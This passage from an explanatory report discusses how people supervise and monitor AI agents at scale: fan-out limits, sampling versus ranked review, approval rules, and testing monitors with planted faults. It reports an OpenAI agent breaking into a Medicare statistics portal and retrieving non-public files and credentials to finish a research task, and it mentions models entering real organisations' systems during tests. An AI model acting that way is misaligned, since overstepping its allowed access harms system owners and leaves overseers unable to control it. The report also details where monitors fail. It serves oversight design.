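| 1 minute in the queue and 3 minutes unnoticed | 18 ÷ (2 + 1 + 3) + 1 | 4 |

A waiting agent does not take up the overseer's time, so the developer could still run ten agents by letting some wait. The lower figure is better understood as the number they can supervise without much loss of performance. An unattended drone can fly into enemy fire, whereas an idle coding agent may waste only a few minutes.

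To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a schedule. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people were assigned to each of four levels of computer support, which ranged from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

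Most of the waiting happened because the participant had not noticed a problem. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue and 82 seconds while the participant worked out and sent a solution. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed only if the participant was not doing anything else at the time. However, they tracked activity through mouse clicks and computer records, so someone thinking hard about a problem might have looked idle.

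Including the delays reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% even with the system that fired by itself, and by up to 67% with other kinds of support. People did worst with a display that highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes. They became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected the drones, and a recommendation that resolved one conflict sometimes created another. Only three people used each display, so some of these differences may reflect the individuals.

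The experiment could not measure how long people took to regain their awareness of one drone's situation after working on another. Cummings and Mitchell counted this time as part of the interaction because mouse activity did not show when a participant had caught up. Catching up may take considerable time for someone who returns to a coding task after an hour.

A fan-out of 10 also leaves the developer in the example with no free time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Staying within 70% would limit the developer to seven agents, even without delays.

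Limits on how many systems one person can supervise vary widely in other work. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe an experiment in which people controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles and did significantly worse with 16. They report a similar limit for air traffic control. These limits may not hold for AI agents, but a company can measure its own. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. With AI agents, performance should be measured only by work that somebody has found to be correct.

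### Four ways to choose what people review

Anthropic's 30,000 agents would need 3,000 overseers on duty at any moment at a fan-out of 10 agents per overseer, and 7,500 at a fan-out of 4. A company with that many agents therefore has to let most of them work unwatched and select some of their work for people to review.

| What people review | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | Nobody has to guess where the faults are | Harm that appears only when several actions are put together |
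| A random sample | It can turn up kinds of fault that nobody expected | Rare faults |
| The actions that could do most harm | Time goes where a mistake would be most costly | Harm from actions that look safe |
| Cases flagged by a monitor or by the agent | Software can screen far more work than people can read | Faults that the monitor or agent does not recognise |

AI agents can take far too many actions for people to read them all. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Checking each one for five seconds would occupy about 8,700 people full time. Anthropic instead uses software that screens every action before the agent carries it out. The software blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month.

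Automatic screening can be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, cite Anthropic's finding that one type of real-time check can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. They also warn that recording every reasoning step and tool call can become impractically expensive, and that someone still has to review the cases the software flags.

**Random samples** require no theory of what might go wrong. Suppose 1% of an agent's finished tasks contain a fault. The chance that n independent tasks are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, that has to be no more than 5%:

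0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

An overseer has to review 299 randomly chosen tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one task out of 100. For a fault in one task out of 1,000, the number rises to 2,995. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in 299 tasks can be fairly confident that the fault rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

The 299 cases must be independent. If an overseer reviews 299 steps from a single task, one misunderstanding may affect them all, so the sample provides very little evidence about other tasks. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. If the reviewer catches only half, about the rate in the experiment with Magentic-UI, the number of tasks to review doubles to 598.

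Random sampling is a very poor way to find rare incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six that were part of incidents where a model had got into real organisations' systems, according to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. A random sample of 299 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the sample would have needed about 55,000 runs.

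**Ranking by possible harm** puts the most consequential work first. Suppose one database deletion in 1,000 is a mistake that takes 500 hours to repair, while one draft report in ten has an error that takes an hour to fix. If a reviewer catches every mistake, checking a deletion saves half an hour on average and checking a report saves six minutes. If both checks take equally long, the reviewer should check deletions first, even though reports are wrong much more often. For repeated checks, the square-root rule suggests checking an agent about twice as often if its expected loss is four times as high.

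A poor ranking of agents can be worse than none. Olsen and Goodrich compare the problem to that of a guard watching security cameras. If the screen shows each camera in turn, the guard may miss a fast intruder. Showing the cameras with the most movement will usually let the guard see more that matters, but in a windstorm the screen will keep showing trees. Similarly, a system that ranks agents by lack of progress could keep sending the overseer back to a task they should abandon.

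**Flagged cases** come from a monitor or from the agent itself. As with alarms, most flags can be false if faults are rare. A monitor can also flag a fault that no reviewer sees. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that later filters can discard flagged transcripts. If a monitor flags 90% of the faulty transcripts and a second filter passes on 60% of those, reviewers will see only 54% of the faulty transcripts.

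The Decoder reports that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company also has an automatic reviewer, which it tested on the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That would have been useful, but someone else would still have had to find the rest.

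An agent can flag its own work with little extra computation because it has already read the material. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* describes a system in which Claude writes a short safety assessment after each response. Claude Fable 5's assessments identified 78% of the conversations that a more compute-intensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

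Those figures measure agreement with another automatic system, so they leave out any harm both systems missed. Claude was also looking for misuse by the people it was talking to. It may be worse at flagging its own mistakes, since it would probably have corrected any it noticed.

### Why some of the review should be random

Suppose a team can read 200 of the 10,000 transcripts that its agents produce each week. A ranking marks 1,000 of the 10,000 as risky, and 3% of those contain a fault. If the team reads only risky transcripts, it will find about six faults a week.

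Suppose a software update introduces a new fault into 2% of the 9,000 transcripts that the ranking marks as safe each week. The agents then produce 180 more faulty transcripts a week, but the team sees none of them. It still finds about six faults a week, so it has no reason to suspect that anything has changed.

The team could instead read 150 risky transcripts and 50 chosen at random from the safe ones. It would then have a 64% chance of finding the new fault in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks, but it would find an average of 1.5 fewer familiar faults each week. Once it knew about the new fault, it could correct the ranking, which would also make the rest of its reading more useful.

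The less the team trusts the ranking, the more of its review should be random. A quarter might be sensible when the ranking is new or the agents have just changed. The share can shrink if the random reviews keep finding nothing, but with no random reviews, the team couldn't tell when the ranking had gone out of date.

### What developers monitor

Anthropic also runs an offline monitor, which examines the agents' work after it is done. According to Mint, the monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and people see about 50 of the most urgent. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the monitor's flag rate as one or two cases per 1,000. If that is a share of all transcripts, people see about one in every one to two million. If they read no others, they depend almost entirely on the automatic ranking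 to show them the right ones.

Some monitors now examine sequences of actions as well as single ones. *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories*, from the data company Snowflake, gives the example of an agent that retrieves restricted financial data while handling a support request and includes it in a reply to someone who has no right to see it. Retrieving data and answering a customer are both routine, so a monitor has to connect the two steps to recognise the leak. Snowflake says it already uses such a monitor internally and plans to sell it as part of a product.

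In November 2026, Anthropic began offering business customers a similar service that looks for patterns across many requests, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). When the software finds something suspicious, it opens a case for the customer's security team. The case leaves out the prompts and responses to protect confidential data, so the team may have to look up the conversation before judging the case, which adds to the interaction time.

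### When an agent should stop and ask

Reviewing a payment or a leak afterward cannot undo it, so agents have to bring some decisions to a person before acting. But each question an agent asks takes the person's attention away from the other agents. In the example with ten coding agents, the developer already gets a question every two minutes.

Anthropic's rules for Claude Duet, an agent that can work while its user is away, sort actions by the approval they need from the user. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) lists examples.

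| Rule | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ask first | Sending a potentially sensitive message, deleting information |
| Ask every time | Making a payment, creating an account |
| Never do it, even with approval | Trading securities, moving money between bank accounts, using someone else's account |

Each request shows the action Duet would take, where, and with what content, including any recipients. This should save the user some time in understanding the situation. An automatic check outside the model doing the task assesses whether the action matches what the user intended. The user's original instruction can also count as consent to send private information, which avoids a needless question. Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks, to limit approval fatigue.

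A system can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless somebody objects, instead of asking first. The Patriot missile system has a mode for each approach. Cummings and colleagues report that soldiers typically left it in the automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to reject a decision to fire. They judged this too short to rule out a false target or tell friend from foe. In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18.

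Overseers with many agents are even less likely to object in time. Suppose the developer looks at each of ten agents for 2 minutes in every 20, and an agent displays a 30-second warning in its own window. If the warning comes at a random moment, the developer has only a one-in-eight chance of looking at that window while the warning is displayed. A lack of objection usually means that nobody saw the warning. Before taking an irreversible action, the agent should therefore wait for an explicit answer and, in the meantime, continue any work that doesn't depend on that answer.

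## Testing whether the monitoring works

An overseer who reports no faults for six months may have had none to find or may have missed them all. The overseer's confidence doesn't show which, since people reviewing agents' code were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they hadn't. Somebody has to test the monitoring to find out before a real failure occurs, and they could measure several things.

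| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where people look | Whether they had a chance to see a signal | Whether they took it in, and what they heard |
| What they know when a tester stops the system | How well they understand it at that moment | Whether they would have acted in time |
| How many planted faults they find | Their success on the test faults | Their success on real faults |
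| How long they take | Whether they could still prevent harm | The delay for faults they never find |
| Whether they intervene correctly | Whether the monitoring prevents harm | Which step went wrong if it does not |

Eye trackers produce the most data, but the data are easy to misread. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people's eyes stopped less often in tasks where they fixed the silent defect (147 stops per minute) than in tasks where they did not (167). But the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another made about seven more stops per minute on the task they got right. Training reviewers to move their eyes less, based on the first comparison, might therefore make each of them worse. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish success from failure.

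### Freezing the display and asking questions

*Situation awareness* means knowing what is going on. Researchers usually divide it into three levels: noticing things, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, developed the most common way to measure it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the displays, asks questions about the system, and compares the answers with the simulator's records.

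Suppose a tester freezes the warming tank on day 50 and questions the overseer. A first-level question is how far the steam valve is open (80%). A second-level question is what that means (scale is blocking half the heat), and a third-level question is how long the controller can hold the temperature (ten more days). An eye tracker would not show whether an overseer who read the valve could answer only the first question.

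A wrong answer about a reading does not always indicate a problem, because an overseer who can look it up in two seconds has little reason to memorise it. The questions can also change the monitoring they are meant to measure, since an overseer asked about a valve may watch it more closely for the rest of the session.

Freezing a real plant is rarely possible, so SAGAT usually requires a simulator. AI agents are easier to pause. A tester could stop an agent between steps, hide its action trace, and ask the overseer which files the agent has changed and what it will do next.

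### Does looking in the right places mean knowing more?

A company could test its monitoring with eye trackers alone if people whose gaze matches the SEEV model's predictions also know more about what is going on. Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, tested for this link with 61 qualified anaesthetists at a German hospital, 30 junior and 31 senior. Each wore an eye tracker while anaesthetising a mannequin.

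While the anaesthetist was inserting the breathing tube, the mannequin's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats a minute and the anaesthetic machine sounded an alarm. For most participants, unrelated things also happened in the room, such as an operating light going off. As soon as the tube was in, the researchers led the anaesthetist out of the room to answer 13 questions.

The researchers used only the expectancy and value terms of SEEV to predict how each person should divide their looking time between four areas, such as the patient and the monitoring equipment. They then calculated how closely each person's looking time matched the prediction, and whether people with closer matches gave better answers. The table shows the correlations, with the statistically significant ones in bold.

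| | Noticing the patient's readings and the alarm | Noticing those and events in the room |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with SEEV, whole procedure | 0.22 | **0.29** |
| Agreement with SEEV, inserting the tube | **0.26** | 0.15 |
| Share of time looking at monitoring equipment, inserting the tube | **0.26** | **0.34** |

The two significant correlations with SEEV account for only 6% to 9% of the variation in scores. They were among six such correlations, all positive, as the theory predicts, but neither would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons. The share of time spent looking at the monitoring equipment, which can be calculated without a model, predicted scores at least as well.

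An expert judged that 16 of the 61 people understood the patient's condition overall, but their agreement with SEEV was also no better than that of the other 45. The study therefore weakly supports using SEEV to measure what people notice, but doesn't support using it to measure what they understand.

One reason for the weak correlations may be that participants hardly differed in where they looked. During the insertion, they spent over 90% of their time looking at the patient and less than 1% on the monitoring equipment, much as the model predicted. Just 13 of the 61 noticed the drop in heart rate, yet a hospital that checked only whether its anaesthetists looked where SEEV predicted would have passed nearly all of them.

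The questioning also had weaknesses. Six of the seven questions about the room had yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 43% on average, close to the junior anaesthetists' 48%. The researchers also questioned each person only once, although they cite a recommendation of 30 to 60 rounds of questions.

### A test with 20 planted faults

A tester can avoid relying on gaze or memory by planting faults and counting how many people find. Suppose a tester plants 20 faults in an agent's finished work, and the reviewers find 14, or 70%. The standard error of that figure is

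√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) = 0.10

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 50% to 90%. An exact calculation, which is better for small samples, gives 46% to 88%. The reviewers may therefore miss anywhere from one fault in eight to about half. If they found 17 of 20 after a change to the display, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted faults and 140 found, the interval would narrow to 64% to 76%.

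The tester also has to include sound work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would find all 20 faults. Finding 14 of the faults while rejecting 4 of 80 sound tasks is much better than finding 14 while rejecting 40.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If the same reviewers found 35 real faults, and they also find 70% of real faults, the work contained about 50 and about 15 remain. The exact interval gives a range of 5 to about 40 remaining. If real faults were only half as likely to be found as planted ones, about 65 would remain.

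Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones. A tester can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, and reviewers are likely to have thought of the same ones. A fault that a person edits into an agent's work may also stand out because its style differs from the rest. Success in the programming experiment depended heavily on the task, so a tester could get almost any score by choosing which faults to plant.

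People may also expect planted faults more than real ones. Reviewers who find several faults a week have a reason to keep looking, but those who see one a year may not. Even an unannounced test can have this effect once people start finding the faults. However, the effect may fade quickly. Participants in the programming experiment caught 39% of silent defects before their first visible failure and 40% afterwards, although they did better on the task immediately after a visible failure.

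A tester can reduce these problems by copying faults from past incidents and planting them rarely, at unpredictable times. This makes the test more realistic, but the team may have to wait a year to collect enough results for a precise estimate. Somebody also has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove the ones nobody found.

The company can tell from a score of 70% how much protection the reviewers provide, but it can't conclude that they were careless, because even an ideal monitor would miss some faults.

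### How long detection takes

Finding a fault is of little use once it has done its damage. The share of faults detected before that point is a better measure than the average delay, because it includes the faults nobody found. Suppose a simulated warming tank overflows ten minutes after its inlet valve sticks open. A tester makes the valve stick ten times, and the overseer notices after 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 17 minutes but misses the other four. The average delay for the six detected faults is 5 minutes, but the overseer noticed only five of the ten faults before the tank overflowed.

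A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how delays can also build up after the event. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed several such sites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

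*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) dates this to 18 June, which was already 19 June in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives the later dates, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
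| From that record to an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours |
| From reading it to confirming the vulnerability | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the breach at the time. The company found it in a review of billions of past runs, which it began after the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Without that unrelated incident, the delay of up to 54 days could have been much longer. There had also been an earlier sign of trouble, when the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency before turning to the Medicare portal.

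OpenAI attributed the next delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Even after this delay, the email said OpenAI had no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the later statement that Gibson reproduces lists credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

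The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days later. If a test had measured only the time until OpenAI recorded the breach, it would have left out the month in which the portal's owners did not know it was vulnerable. It would also have counted the breach as detected without checking whether OpenAI then did the right thing.

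OpenAI has since added real-time monitoring of models in training. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that this monitoring allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster, but a single case cannot show how many breaches the new monitoring misses.

Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. How reassuring this is depends on whether the review would have found one. Anthropic could test that by planting transcripts altered to include a breach and publishing the share the review catches.

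### Article 14 and the ability to monitor

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
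- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 14 would probably not have applied to the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, even in Europe, because the act largely exempts testing before release.

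Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it does not specify what share of faults an overseer must detect or how quickly. A provider could cite a clear display, a training course and a stop button as evidence that people can monitor the system, but none of these shows that they would notice a fault. OpenAI could have found the Medicare breach as early as the day it happened, because it had kept records of the run, but it did not look at them for weeks.

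A fault has to get through several steps before anyone prevents the harm. Suppose a company's logs record 99% of faults, somebody looks at 30% of those in time, recognises 60% of the ones they look at, and responds correctly to 80% of the ones they recognise. The share of faults that the company deals with is

0.99 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.14

The company can truthfully say it can monitor 99% of faults, but it stops only 14%. Logging every fault would leave that figure at about 14%, while reviewing twice as many of the recorded faults in time to stop them would raise it to 29%.
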